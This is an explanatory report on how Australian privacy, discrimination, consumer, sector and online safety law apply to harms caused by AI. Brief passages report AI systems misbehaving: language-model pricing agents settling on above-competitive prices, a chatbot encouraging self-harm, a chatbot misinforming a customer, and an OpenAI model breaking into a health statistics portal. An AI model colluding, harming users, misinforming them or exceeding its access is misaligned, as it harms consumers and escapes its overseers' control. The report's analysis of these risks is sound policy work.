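On 31 August 2026 the government released a draft bill to follow the 2024 amendments, with submissions open until 18 September. Rountree and colleagues reported that the government intended to introduce the bill before the end of the year. There was no report by 6 December that it had done so, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth cautions in *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* that the government could still change or drop the draft.

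The Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) would allow an organisation to collect, use or disclose personal information only if this was lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The organisation would have to consider what a reasonable person would expect, whether less information would do, whether people had a genuine choice, and whether any harm was proportionate to the benefits. For sensitive information, the test would apply on top of consent, so a life insurer could not justify an unfair use of medical records merely because the customer had agreed to it. The draft also confirms that deriving new information about someone counts as collecting it, and that a person can be identifiable without being named.

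Other clauses would help AI developers and their customers. An organisation could take sensitive information from a publicly available document without consent, even if readers had to register or pay to see it. A developer that copied public web pages to train a model would still have to meet the fairness test, but it would no longer face the consent requirement on which Clearview lost. The exception that Bunnings used would remain, and an organisation that qualified for it would not have to get consent or meet the fairness test. The draft would therefore do little to settle the dispute over facial recognition in shops.

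Suppliers would gain from a separate exemption for "processors", organisations that handle data on a customer's documented instructions. The customer would be liable for most breaches instead. Rountree and colleagues call technology suppliers "the real winners" and expect many to rewrite their contracts to qualify. A clinic could then be liable for an AI note-taking service it had no practical way to inspect, unless the supplier had gone beyond its instructions, for example by training its own model on the patients' records.

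People could also ask a digital platform to erase their information if its corporate group had revenue of at least A$500 million or the service had at least 2.5 million monthly users. The platform could refuse where erasure was technically impossible or infeasible. Rountree and colleagues consider the effect on AI training data a key open issue, since removing a file's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the file. DECA goes further than the draft on this point because it wants consent for AI training to be explicit and revocable.

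Rountree and colleagues, lawyers at the commercial firm Allens, say businesses' main concerns are that the fairness test is ambiguous, that the government has published no estimate of the costs, and that firms need at least two years to prepare. The complaint about ambiguity has some merit after Bunnings, because the new test also requires an organisation to weigh several factors, none of them decisive. More time would not resolve the ambiguity, although detailed OAIC guidance might. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) presents the test as a way to stop companies from collecting more personal information than they need or using it in ways people would never expect.

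For years before the draft appeared, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch argued for a fairness test, an end to the small business exemption and a right for individuals to sue over breaches of the Act. The draft includes only the fairness test, and it leaves the employee records exemption unchanged. The government's 2023 review of the Act also proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about how an organisation makes significant automated decisions. The government agreed to that proposal at the time, but none of the draft's six schedules includes it.

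## Consumer, discrimination and negligence law: who answers when AI causes harm

Privacy law does little for a person who loses a job or money because of an AI system's output. To get compensation, that person usually must rely on discrimination law, the Australian Consumer Law or negligence law. Each requires different proof and applies to different companies in the AI supply chain.

Suppose a Melbourne retailer pays A$2,000 a month for an online tool that ranks job applicants. The developer, a Californian company with no office in Australia, trained the tool on records of people other employers had hired. A 58-year-old woman with 30 years' experience applies for a payroll job. The tool ranks her 90th out of 200, a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, and she receives a standard rejection email. The tool tends to rank older people lower, but neither she nor the retailer knows this.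 She could try four claims.

| Claim | Whom she could sue | What she must prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct age discrimination | Retailer; perhaps the developer for its part in it | Her age was one reason for the treatment she got | Developer: the model and its training data |
| Indirect age discrimination | Retailer; perhaps the developer for its part in it | The retailer's practice disadvantages people of her age | Retailer: every applicant's ranking |
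| Misleading conduct | Retailer | The retailer misled her about the job or how it would choose, and this cost her something | Retailer: how it really used the tool |
| Negligence | Retailer or developer | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Developer: test results. Retailer: its own checks |

### Age discrimination

The federal Age Discrimination Act 2004 bans age discrimination in choosing whom to hire and in the arrangements for making that choice. A ranking tool is probably one of those arrangements, so the retailer cannot escape liability just because a recruiter made the final decision. State and territory acts contain similar bans.

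To prove direct discrimination, the applicant must show that the retailer treated her less favourably than it would have treated a younger person in similar circumstances, and that one of the reasons was her age or a characteristic that people of her age generally have. The retailer's use of a tool that marked down everyone who graduated before 1995 would probably meet this test.

Such claims are easiest to prove when someone has programmed an explicit rule. Pursuit's *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem* describes an American case in which iTutor Group's hiring system automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. One applicant exposed the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. A model trained on past hiring decisions may contain no such rule. It might favour certain job titles or software skills that together correlate closely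 with age, even if it never received a date of birth.

Indirect discrimination fits the example better. The applicant must show that the retailer imposed a condition or practice, here a high enough ranking, that disadvantages people of her age or is likely to. Suppose 100 of the applicants were over 45 and only three of them made the top 20. The recruiter would have read 3% of the older group's applications and 17% of the younger group's. That difference would be useful evidence, although the act sets no numerical threshold. The retailer would have to prove that its practice was reasonable, perhaps by showing that high-ranked people do payroll work better, but its only evidence may be the developer's marketing.

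The applicant cannot see any of these figures. A court can order a company to hand over documents before a case starts, but she needs reasonable grounds to believe she may have a claim, and a standard rejection email provides none. If she suspects age bias, she has to take her complaint to the Human Rights Commission before she can sue under the federal act. Since October 2024, people who lose such cases have usually not had to pay the employer's legal costs, which removes a major deterrent to suing but doesn't help her find out about the bias.

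The Fair Work Act 2009 may only partly solve the problem of proof. If she alleges under it that the retailer refused to hire her because of her age, the court presumes that this was the reason unless the retailer proves otherwise. But courts look at the actual reasons of whoever made the decision, and the recruiter could truthfully testify that he read the top 20 applications and never knew her age. It is unsettled whether that answer is good enough when software did the sorting.

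She might also pursue the developer, because the Age Discrimination Act extends liability to anyone who causes, induces, aids or permits unlawful discrimination. In *Elliott v Nanda* (2001), the Federal Court applied a similar provision to the Commonwealth, whose employment service had kept referring young women to a doctor's practice after others had complained of sexual harassment there. By analogy, a developer that knew its tool was biased and kept selling it would be at risk of liability. A developer that never tested for bias would be harder to hold liable, so the rule may discourage testing.

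An American case against the software company Workday raises the same question. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. In Australia, *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm* (Sheard, 2022) found that regulators had not yet analysed the legal issues and courts had given no guidance on them.

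AI recruitment tools are common among larger employers. *How to protect jobseekers from AI-enabled discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) cites the Responsible AI Index, which found that 62% of organisations used AI "moderately" or "extensively" in recruitment in 2024. The share among all employers would be lower if the 2024 sample, like the 2025 one, included only organisations already using or introducing AI.

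The main Australian research on bias is Sheard's *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, a qualitative study of how employers use AI hiring systems, published through Melbourne Law School. According to HCAMag's *Use of AI in Australian hiring systems may 'solidify' discrimination*, she found that the systems may entrench old forms of hiring discrimination and create new ones. For example, an online assessment can exclude people who lack a computer or the skills to use one. The study identifies ways discrimination can happen but does not measure how often Australian employers' tools rank older people lower. That would take an audit, such as one that submitted pairs of applications identical except for signs of age.

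### Misleading conduct and unsafe products

The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and separately bans misleading people about jobs on offer. If the retailer's advertisement promised that a recruiter would read every application, it misled the applicant. It would not matter that the manager who wrote the advertisement believed the promise. A business that acts honestly and reasonably can still breach the general ban, as the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains. A business can also mislead by staying silent about a fact that people would reasonably expect it to disclose.

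Opacity matters less for this claim, because the applicant does not need to understand the model to compare the advertisement with what the retailer did. Her difficulty is proving loss. The false promise may have caused her to lose only an evening's work on the application, since the ranking, not the promise, kept her from an interview.

The rules on defective products would not help her, because missing out on a job is not an injury, but they matter for other uses of AI. They require a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a safety defect in its goods, even if those people cannot prove that it was careless. A chatbot that encouraged a user to self-harm might cause such an injury, but the user would first have to show that the chatbot counts as "goods". The legislation's definition of personal injury also excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The Australian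 Treasury cites an argument that people could still recover compensation for lesser mental harm in some cases, but no court has applied these rules to any psychological harm.

When the manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the consumer law treats the importer as the manufacturer, so someone hurt by an imported robot vacuum cleaner has a local company to sue. But software delivered over the internet may have no importer.

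### Negligence

Negligence has four elements, and the applicant would struggle with at least three of them.

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. Courts readily find that a manufacturer owes one to people it might physically injure, but they are more cautious when the harm is only financial. They consider whether the defendant knew that a particular group was at risk, whether those people could protect themselves, and whether liability would be open-ended. A job applicant cannot inspect the hiring tool or opt out of it, which supports a duty. But the developer might process millions of applications a year, and a court could hesitate to make it liable to every applicant.

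Breach is her strongest element. To prove it, she must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk. Comparing the rankings of older and younger applicants costs little, and the government's voluntary guidance recommends testing before deployment. She would still need the developer's or retailer's test records to show what they failed to do.

To prove causation, she must show that she would probably have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken care. An unbiased tool might have ranked her 30th, still outside the top 20. Even in the top 20, she would have had to beat 19 others for one job. Discrimination law is more generous because unfair treatment during selection is itself unlawful. She would need to show that she might have got the job only if she claimed lost wages.

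Discrimination law also compensates people for humiliation and distress. Negligence law compensates distress only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, so her claim would mostly be for the wages she might have earned.

Having several defendants can reduce what a claimant recovers. When carelessness causes purely financial loss, Australian courts generally divide responsibility among the wrongdoers, and each pays only its own share. If a court held the developer 70% responsible and the retailer 30%, and the claimant could not collect from the developer, she would recover only 30% of her loss. The same rule applies to many claims for misleading conduct.

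### Passing the loss to the developer

The contract between the retailer and the developer cannot reduce what the retailer owes the applicant, because she never agreed to it. But it can determine which company bears the cost. Suppose the retailer has to pay her A$60,000 for age discrimination, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or A$24,000. Even if the retailer proves that the developer broke the contract, it can recover only that amount.

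The retailer might have a stronger claim under the consumer guarantees, which are minimum standards that the law adds to sales. They also cover most business purchases under A$100,000. The Australian Treasury gives the example of a small business that pays A$1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them, but it may have a claim against the supplier because the chatbot was not fit for its purpose. The same reasoning applies to a hiring tool that cannot rank people lawfully.

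The supplier cannot exclude the guarantees. But for products that households do not normally buy, its contract can generally limit the retailer to a remedy such as having the service supplied again, provided this is fair and reasonable. That remedy would be worthless to the retailer if it meant another month of biased rankings. If the retailer has fewer than 100 employees or turns over less than A$10 million a year, it could ask a court to strike out an unfair term in a standard-form contract. A larger company would mostly have to rely on the terms it had negotiated.

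The guarantees that apply depend on whether the tool is a good or a service. In a case against the American games company Valve, the Federal Court held that downloaded software was a good, but that some of the data supplied with it might not be. A tool that runs on the developer's servers is probably a service. The developer must then use due care and skill in providing it, but a failure to do so may be harder for the retailer to prove than a defect in a product. The rules that make manufacturers liable for unsafe goods would not apply to it.

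The developer's location adds to the difficulty. Since 2022, a person suing in the Federal Court has not needed the court's permission to serve documents on a defendant overseas. But if the developer has no assets in Australia and ignores a judgment against it, the retailer or the applicant would have to ask an American court to enforce it. Getting internal records from a foreign company that is not a party to the case is also slow. As a result, the applicant will nearly always sue the retailer, which knows less about the tool than the developer.

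### Treasury's review of the consumer law

The Treasury began its review in October 2024 and published the final report a year later. It concluded that the consumer law's broad principles generally suit AI, and that consumers in Australia have protections similar to, and sometimes better than, those in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It found no reason to give the ACCC new powers because of AI. The report makes six findings rather than formal recommendations, but they identify three places where amendments could make the law clearer:

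- **Goods.** The definition already includes computer software. Parliament could expressly add digital products, so that fewer buyers have to work out which rules apply.
- **Manufacturer.** The definition covers someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods". That wording suits a caravan maker better than a company that adapts another firm's AI model.
- **The time of supply.** A manufacturer is not liable for a safety defect that did not exist when it supplied the goods. A smart fridge might become unsafe after a software update that the manufacturer sent years later, so the defence may need to depend on when the manufacturer gave up control.

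In its review, the Treasury rejected larger changes. Some submitters wanted a separate legal category for digital products, as in Britain, but the Treasury thought this would add to disputes over how to classify mixed products. Others worried that small businesses would be liable when a chatbot invented facts, and the Treasury replied that businesses must ensure their technology is fit for use. It also kept the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time of supply. A manufacturer cannot use this defence merely by saying it did not expect a particular output.

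On 3 October 2025 the government accepted the broad conclusion in the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). It set no date for the minor changes and still has to consult the states and territories on them.

The review is weakest in its treatment of proof. The Australian Treasury acknowledges that consumers may struggle to get technical evidence, and that companies may regard it as a trade secret. To get a refund, a consumer need only show that a product malfunctioned, but to get damages they must also show that the malfunction caused their loss. The European Commission proposed that courts presume causation in some AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed such a rule, and said a detailed study of the burden of proof was beyond the review's scope.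 But people who cannot get technical records rarely bring cases, so there would be few cases to study even if the problem were common.

### Would better enforcement be enough?

The argument for relying on existing law is strongest where a well-funded regulator can sue. The ACCC won its case against the hotel comparison site Trivago without needing an AI-specific law. It sued in 2018 over television advertisements that presented the site as a way to find the cheapest rooms, when Trivago's ranking algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it and often put a more expensive offer first. Trivago is based in Germany and its algorithm was confidential, but expert witnesses analysed how it worked, and in 2022 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million.

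Supporters of this approach also warn about the cost of new rules. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible for competition, argued in the Australian Treasury's *Competition policy for invisible agents* (2026) that large firms can afford complicated compliance systems more easily than their challengers can. He favoured using existing laws where they fit and strengthening them where they have clear gaps. Court decisions about AI products should also reduce some of the uncertainty without legislation.

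Critics reply that a right has little value to someone who cannot use it. In the 2023 Australian Consumer Survey, which the Australian Treasury cites, 31% of people who had recently had a problem with a purchase and taken action said it remained unresolved. A third of the others were unhappy with the result, so more than half had no satisfactory outcome. The survey covered all kinds of products, and buyers, unlike the rejected job applicant, know that they have a problem.

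She also has no regulator equivalent to the ACCC. The Human Rights Commission can investigate whether employers are taking reasonable measures to prevent sex discrimination at work, and can issue compliance notices if they are not, but it has no such power over age discrimination. The Commission could investigate the employer's systems without waiting for a complaint if the tool ranked women lower, but because the tool ranks older people lower, any action depends on an individual complaint.

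The case for relying on enforcement alone therefore seems much stronger for consumer law than for discrimination law. With more money, the ACCC would probably bring more cases like Trivago's. More funding would help the Human Rights Commission settle complaints faster, but applicants would still not know that they had something to complain about. They could find out only if employers tested their rankings and kept the results, and someone had the legal power to ask for them.

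The Australian Government wrote in the National AI Plan that it was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. In July 2026, ministers named five priority areas, which included workplace AI but not discrimination law.

### Surveillance pricing and AI agents that shop

Consumer law was among those priorities, and Rowland and colleagues promised to examine how it should deal with surveillance pricing and agentic commerce. The law firm Gadens defines surveillance pricing as using AI and personal data to set individual prices according to what each customer seems willing to pay. Agentic commerce means letting an AI agent make purchasing decisions for a consumer with little human oversight.

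Leigh gives the example of two people shopping for the same fridge, one at leisure and the other because theirs broke down overnight. A seller's software could infer the second buyer's urgency from browsing or location data and raise the price. Some personal pricing is harmless or useful, such as student discounts. But neither fridge buyer knows what the other paid, so neither can tell whether the price is fair.

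The consumer group CHOICE says in *Have your say on surveillance pricing* that no current law prevents the practice. That is slightly too broad. A shop cannot claim to offer everyone the same price when it doesn't, and discrimination law generally prevents it from charging more because of a customer's race. Privacy law limits the data it can use. But charging one person more than another is not in itself unlawful, and consumer law may do little to stop a seller that makes no false claim about its prices.

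A broader ban on unfair conduct could address some of these problems. The Australian Treasury's *Banning unfair trading tricks and traps* (2026) announced a bill in April 2026 to ban unfair trading practices, subscription traps and hidden fees. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission from consumer advocates on Treasury’s consultation on unfair trading practices* (2026) had criticised an earlier draft for having too many exceptions and said that the existing ban on misleading conduct misses many harmful practices. According to Gupta's *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia* (2026), the bans on subscription traps and hidden fees will start on 1 July 2027. How far the general ban on unfair trading practices would restrict personalised prices would depend on what courts consider unfair.

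AI agents could compare more products than a shopper has time to read about, but they could also make biased advice harder to notice. In one of Leigh's examples, a consumer asks an agent for running shoes under $100, and the agent favours shops that use a particular payment system, so a small shop with better shoes drops down the list. Sellers could also learn which wording or images move a product up an agent's rankings and change their listings accordingly.

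Researchers have found in simulated markets that sellers' pricing agents built on language models can settle on prices above the competitive level. Competition law has traditionally focused on communication between rivals, which may be absent in these cases. According to *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers*, the ACCC has warned that companies may dispute their liability for what their agents do. Tamil Murasu (2026), a Tamil-language newspaper in Singapore, reported in November that Australia was consulting on updating its competition laws for AI.

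Leigh argues that a company should answer for the agents it deploys. He points to a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Leigh also wants agents to disclose commissions, rival sellers to have fair access to the agents, and regulators to be able to test them. For example, the ACCC could send simulated shoppers with different apparent incomes to the same site and compare the prices they get. He suggests that companies keep records of their pricing agents' instructions, data and results. If a company deletes such records, a later case against it may be much harder to prove. These proposals are a minister's suggestions.

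Existing law is fairly clear that an AI agent's provider engages in misleading conduct if it falsely claims to put the consumer first. The law is less clear when a seller writes a listing to manipulate a consumer's agent. Australian law allows automated systems to form contracts, so the purchase may bind the consumer even though no human read the listing. If the listing contains a false statement, the consumer can argue that the seller misled her through her agent. But if every statement is true and the seller has only learned which phrases make the agent more likely to choose a product, she may have paid too much even though neither she nor her agent was told anything false.

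## Finance, medicine and work: what sector regulators already require

A rejected job applicant usually has to find out for herself that a hiring tool was biased. Some sector regulators can examine an AI system before anyone complains, and the medicines regulator can do so before anyone uses it. Finance, medicine and work differ in what brings a system under the rules, what someone must show before using it, who checks it, and what happens when it fails.

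### Finance: a licence for the firm, none for the model

A business needs a licence from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) to lend to consumers or give financial advice. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) also supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees to keep them solvent and operating. A licensed firm's duties cover everything it does, whatever software it uses. It must provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", manage its risks, employ people who understand its technology and take responsibility for work it outsources. But it does not have to show a regulator a model before using it, even to score loan applicants.

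ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) was the regulator's first examination of how licensees use AI in ways that affect consumers. It covered 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, and 624 uses of AI that were running or in development in December 2023. The firms mostly used AI cautiously, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, flagging possible fraud and giving scripted chatbot answers, and it generally assisted human decisions rather than replacing them. Generative AI made up 5% of the uses that were running but 22% of those in development.

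Only 12 of the firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and 10 had policies on telling customers about AI. None appeared to have a specific way for customers to contest an AI-assisted outcome. Fourteen planned to use more AI, but only one of them seemed to have strengthened its governance first.

One lender used a model bought from an outside supplier to help decide who got credit. About ten months after launch, a senior committee learned from an internal report that the model was a "black box" and that nobody could explain what was affecting applicants' scores. The lender kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model. The lender could not have given a proper explanation to applicants it refused in that time.

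ASIC did not test the results of individual models, so its review is evidence of how well prepared firms were to find harm but does not measure how much harm there was. ASIC supported the mandatory guardrails the government was then planning, but told licensees not to wait for them.

APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. In a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026, it reported that all were using AI and that many were trying or introducing it in areas such as insurance claims and loan applications (APRA, 2026). Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to question management and relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Firms also tended to check models at a single point in time, although performance can decline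 after launch.

These weaknesses resemble those ASIC found two years earlier. A lack of money is unlikely to be the main cause, because APRA looked only at large firms. APRA now expects firms to list their AI uses, involve a person in high-risk decisions, monitor models continuously and keep a fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. ASIC published its own letter on 8 May, according to Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*. Much of the letter's advice concerned cyber attacks. ASIC also told firms to put the letter before their boards, according to Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*.

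Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much APRA's letter changed. APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter* argues that the expectations go materially beyond the wording of the binding standards on risk management, operational risk and information security. If a bank ignored the letter, APRA would need to base any enforcement case on one of those standards or on legislation. A bank still has good reasons to comply, because APRA supervises it continuously and can make it hold more capital.

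A bank generally has to notify APRA of a serious failure within 72 hours. OpenAI faced no rule nearly as strict after its model broke into the health statistics portal. Customers can take a dispute to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free ombudsman whose decisions bind the firm if the customer accepts them. This would help a customer whose bank's chatbot misled them about a fee, but it would help the black-box lender's rejected applicants much less, because AFCA generally cannot consider complaints about how a lender assessed credit risk.

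### Medicine: the maker's purpose decides

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software as a medical device based on what its maker intends it to do. Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* lists the qualifying purposes, which include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting and treating. TGA guidance updated in February 2026 applies this test whatever the underlying technology, according to RegASK's *Australia TGA Updates Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The TGA determines the purpose from a product's labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a disclaimer does not keep software outside regulation if the maker's other material contradicts it.

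Some products with a health purpose fall outside the full rules. The TGA's *Understanding if changes to software-based medical device regulation affect you* describes exclusions and exemptions that began in February 2021 to spare suppliers unnecessary oversight. Many wellness apps are excluded altogether. Some tools that only help clinicians make decisions don't have to be on the TGA's register, but their makers must still meet the safety requirements.

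For everything else, the amount of checking depends on the risk class. For diagnostic software, the class depends on how serious the disease is and whether the results go to a clinician or directly to the patient.

| Disease or condition | Software makes the diagnosis | Software informs a clinician's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Could cause death or severe deterioration without urgent treatment, or is a high risk to public health | Class III | Class IIb |
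| Serious, or a moderate risk to public health | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Any other | Class IIa | Class I |

A phone app that tells people whether a mole is a melanoma would probably be in Class III, the highest class. If the same software gave its analysis only to a dermatologist, it would probably be in Class IIb. Makers of most Class I software certify their own compliance. For the higher classes, the TGA or an overseas body it accepts must assess the maker's evidence before the product goes on the register.

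The device also needs a sponsor, a person or company in Australia that applies for registration and answers to the TGA. A hospital using a Californian diagnostic tool therefore has a local sponsor to pursue, unlike the retailer whose biased hiring tool came from a Californian developer. The sponsor must report within ten days any death or serious deterioration linked to the device, and the TGA can order a recall or take the device off the register. The TGA does not compensate patients, who would have to rely on consumer or negligence law.

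The TGA asked in September and October 2024 whether these rules suited AI. It received 53 responses and published 14 findings on 25 July 2025, according to MinterEllison's *TGA publishes consultation findings*. It concluded mainly that the rules were broadly suitable but needed targeted changes. Chambers' *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation* points out that the TGA gave no timetable for any legislation.

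AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, were the most immediate problem. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises has no medical purpose, and developers have often said that scribes are not medical devices. But the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that many scribes also proposed diagnoses or treatments. The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* quotes the regulator's conclusion that scribes with these functions "require pre-market approval". Vendors mostly welcomed the prospect of clearer guidance, provided it did not stifle innovation.

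The boundary is easy to cross by accident. A clinic might buy a scribe that only takes notes, and a routine update six months later might add a panel of "possible conditions". The scribe would then probably be an unapproved medical device. The TGA has since published guidance on scribes, and Clayton Utz reports that medical software is one of the TGA's 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027. That should deter established vendors, but it is less clear how the TGA would notice every such update, given how often suppliers change their software.

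General chatbots are the larger gap. A company that sells patients a symptom checker built on a language model is supplying software for a medical purpose, and needs approval unless an exclusion applies. The company that trained the model generally doesn't need approval if it offers the model for general use and makes no medical claims. A man with chest pain could therefore get identical advice from a registered device or from a general chatbot that no health regulator has assessed.

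There is a reasonable case for regulating by purpose, because the TGA could hardly test every medical question someone might ask a general chatbot. But this approach lets a developer stay outside the rules by saying little about health, even if it knows that many people use its product for medical advice. Mental health tools raise a similar problem, because the 2021 changes excluded many of them. MinterEllison reports that the TGA called for an urgent review of how they are regulated.

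### Work: consultation and a duty of safety

Workplace rules apply to nearly every employer, whether or not it holds a licence or makes medical claims. They don't require outside approval. For example, a warehouse can start using software to allocate shifts and set picking targets without showing it to a regulator, as long as it meets its duties to consult workers and keep them safe.

The Australian Government (2026) set out employers' duties to consult staff in its March response to a parliamentary inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces. Employers have to consult about roster changes and about significant workplace changes, which could include introducing AI. But the usual clause in industry awards applies only after the employer has made a definite decision, when it may already have signed the software contract. Workers can then argue about training or redundancies more easily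 than about whether to buy the system. Still, an employer that makes someone redundant without the consultation an award requires loses a defence against an unfair dismissal claim.

Safety law also requires consultation, and in principle it applies earlier. Under model laws that every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, a business must protect workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Victoria's duties are similar. The risks include psychological ones, so before a warehouse operator introduces software, it should consider whether the software will set an exhausting pace. Designers and suppliers of equipment have safety duties as well. The Australian Government says these duties extend to software, but Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, is checking that they do. Until that is settled, an inspector has a firmer legal basis for acting against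 the employer than against the software's designer or supplier.

The New South Wales act on digital work systems, which received assent on 18 February 2026, is meant to make these duties more explicit. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to include a fairly simple rostering program. Law Society Journal's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists four risks that businesses would have to consider when they allocate work through such a system: excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions.

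Only the act's provisions for preparing guidelines had begun by mid-2026, when the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, last set out its position in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The rest cannot begin until at least a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines. Its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out plans for two rounds of targeted consultation, then four to six weeks of public comment. Employers in the state already have to manage risks from these systems under the general safety duty, so the delay matters most for the new inspection power.

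That power belongs to union officials with a safety entry permit. They can already inspect a work system if they suspect a breach, but looking at a screen reveals little about how software sets targets. Under the act they could require the business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect the system, after at least 48 hours' notice. Nothing in privacy or discrimination law comes as close to giving affected people a way to examine an algorithm. The power still depends on a union official suspecting a breach, and on the employer being able to explain software it may have bought from someone else. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, written for the employer group Business NSW, Greenwood (2026) wanted the guidelines to define the key terms. The law firm Holding Redlich expects SafeWork NSW to start with education and improvement notices. It says the regulator has promised about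 20 specialist inspectors for psychological hazards, who will also cover digital systems.

The federal government has been slower to legislate. The parliamentary inquiry recommended a safety code of practice, according to OHS Reps' *AI and the Future of Work*. In its response, the Australian Government promised further analysis of workplace law and left most regulation of surveillance to the states and territories. Safe Work Australia issued guidance on AI risks in July. That month, Rowland and colleagues named workplace safety as one of five priorities for the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, where government, unions and employers meet. The forum can help them agree on rules but has no power to make them. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that a review of the model safety laws, released in October, called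 for a national strategy on AI.

The ACTU, the national union body, wants protections in legislation and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Its *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* cited the 850 job cuts Qantas announced that day as the airline accelerated its use of AI. Safety and consultation law would do little to prevent such cuts, because an employer that consults properly and pays redundancy can generally go ahead. The Business Council of Australia's *Adopting AI in the workplace* also favours consulting workers and sharing the gains with them, but presents this as best practice that depends on executive leadership. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* reports that businesses told the safety review they wanted simple, industry-based laws, and that concern is growing about differences between states.

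### One fault in three sectors

| | Finance | Medicine | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A licensed or prudentially regulated firm uses the system | The maker intends a medical purpose and no exclusion applies | A business uses the system in ways that affect its workers |
| What comes before use | Adequate risk controls; no approval of the model | Evidence of safety and performance; usually registration | Risk management and consultation; no approval |
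| Who checks | ASIC and APRA, mainly through the firm's governance | The TGA or an accepted overseas body; the maker itself for most of Class I | Safety inspectors; union permit holders who suspect a breach |
| What follows a failure | Reports to APRA; penalties; complaints to AFCA | Incident reports; recall; removal from the register | Improvement notices; prosecution; some claims under the Fair Work Act |

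Suppose a language model ranks messages by urgency but tends to rank those in poor English too low. A bank uses it to sort requests from customers who cannot meet their repayments. A clinic uses a version sold for assessing patients' symptoms, and a warehouse uses it to decide which workers' requests for lighter duties a manager sees first.

The clinic's supplier would probably have needed evidence that the ranking was safe before selling it, and a good assessor might have asked how it performed for patients with limited English. APRA could ask whether anyone was monitoring the bank's model, but it might never look at that model. The warehouse could have used its system without anyone outside examining it. Yet a worker who injures her back while her request sits at the bottom of the list may be worse off than a patient who waits an extra 20 minutes.

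Some of this variation makes sense. A diagnostic tool does much the same job in every clinic, so one assessment can protect many patients. A shift-allocation system may be harmless in one warehouse and dangerous in another with different targets, and approving each employer's settings in advance would be slow and expensive. This is a good argument against copying the TGA's register into workplace law, but a much weaker argument against requiring employers to test for foreseeable faults and keep the results available to inspectors.

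An estate agent could use the same model to rank messages from rental applicants. Privacy, consumer and discrimination law would apply, but the agent would need no financial licence or medical registration, and the applicants are not its workers. A family whose message the model ranked last would be in much the same position as the rejected job applicant.

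## Online safety law, chatbots and deepfakes

Online safety law covers many chatbots and image generators that need no financial licence or medical registration. The Online Safety Act 2021 gives the eSafety Commissioner powers over services that Australians use, including those run by overseas companies. The act was designed mainly to get harmful material taken down. Its industry codes later required services to prevent some of that material, and the digital duty of care will make prevention the main obligation.

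### Removal notices and reporting notices

The commissioner can order a service to remove bullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal material such as child sexual abuse. The service usually has 24 hours to comply. For child bullying and adult abuse, someone must first complain to the service and give it 48 hours to act. A victim of intimate image abuse can go straight to the commissioner, whether the image is a photograph or an AI fake.

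Removal notices are much less useful against chatbots. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot, an app that simulates a friend or partner, that she wants to hurt herself, and it encourages her. Nobody else has seen the conversation, and deleting it would not undo the harm.

The commissioner can also make companies report on what they do to keep users safe. In October 2025 the commissioner required four companion chatbot companies, including the American company behind Character.AI, to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. They faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for not answering. But a company that truthfully reported weak safeguards did not break the law by having them, because it was reporting against government expectations, which Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) describes as non-binding.

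### What the codes require of AI services

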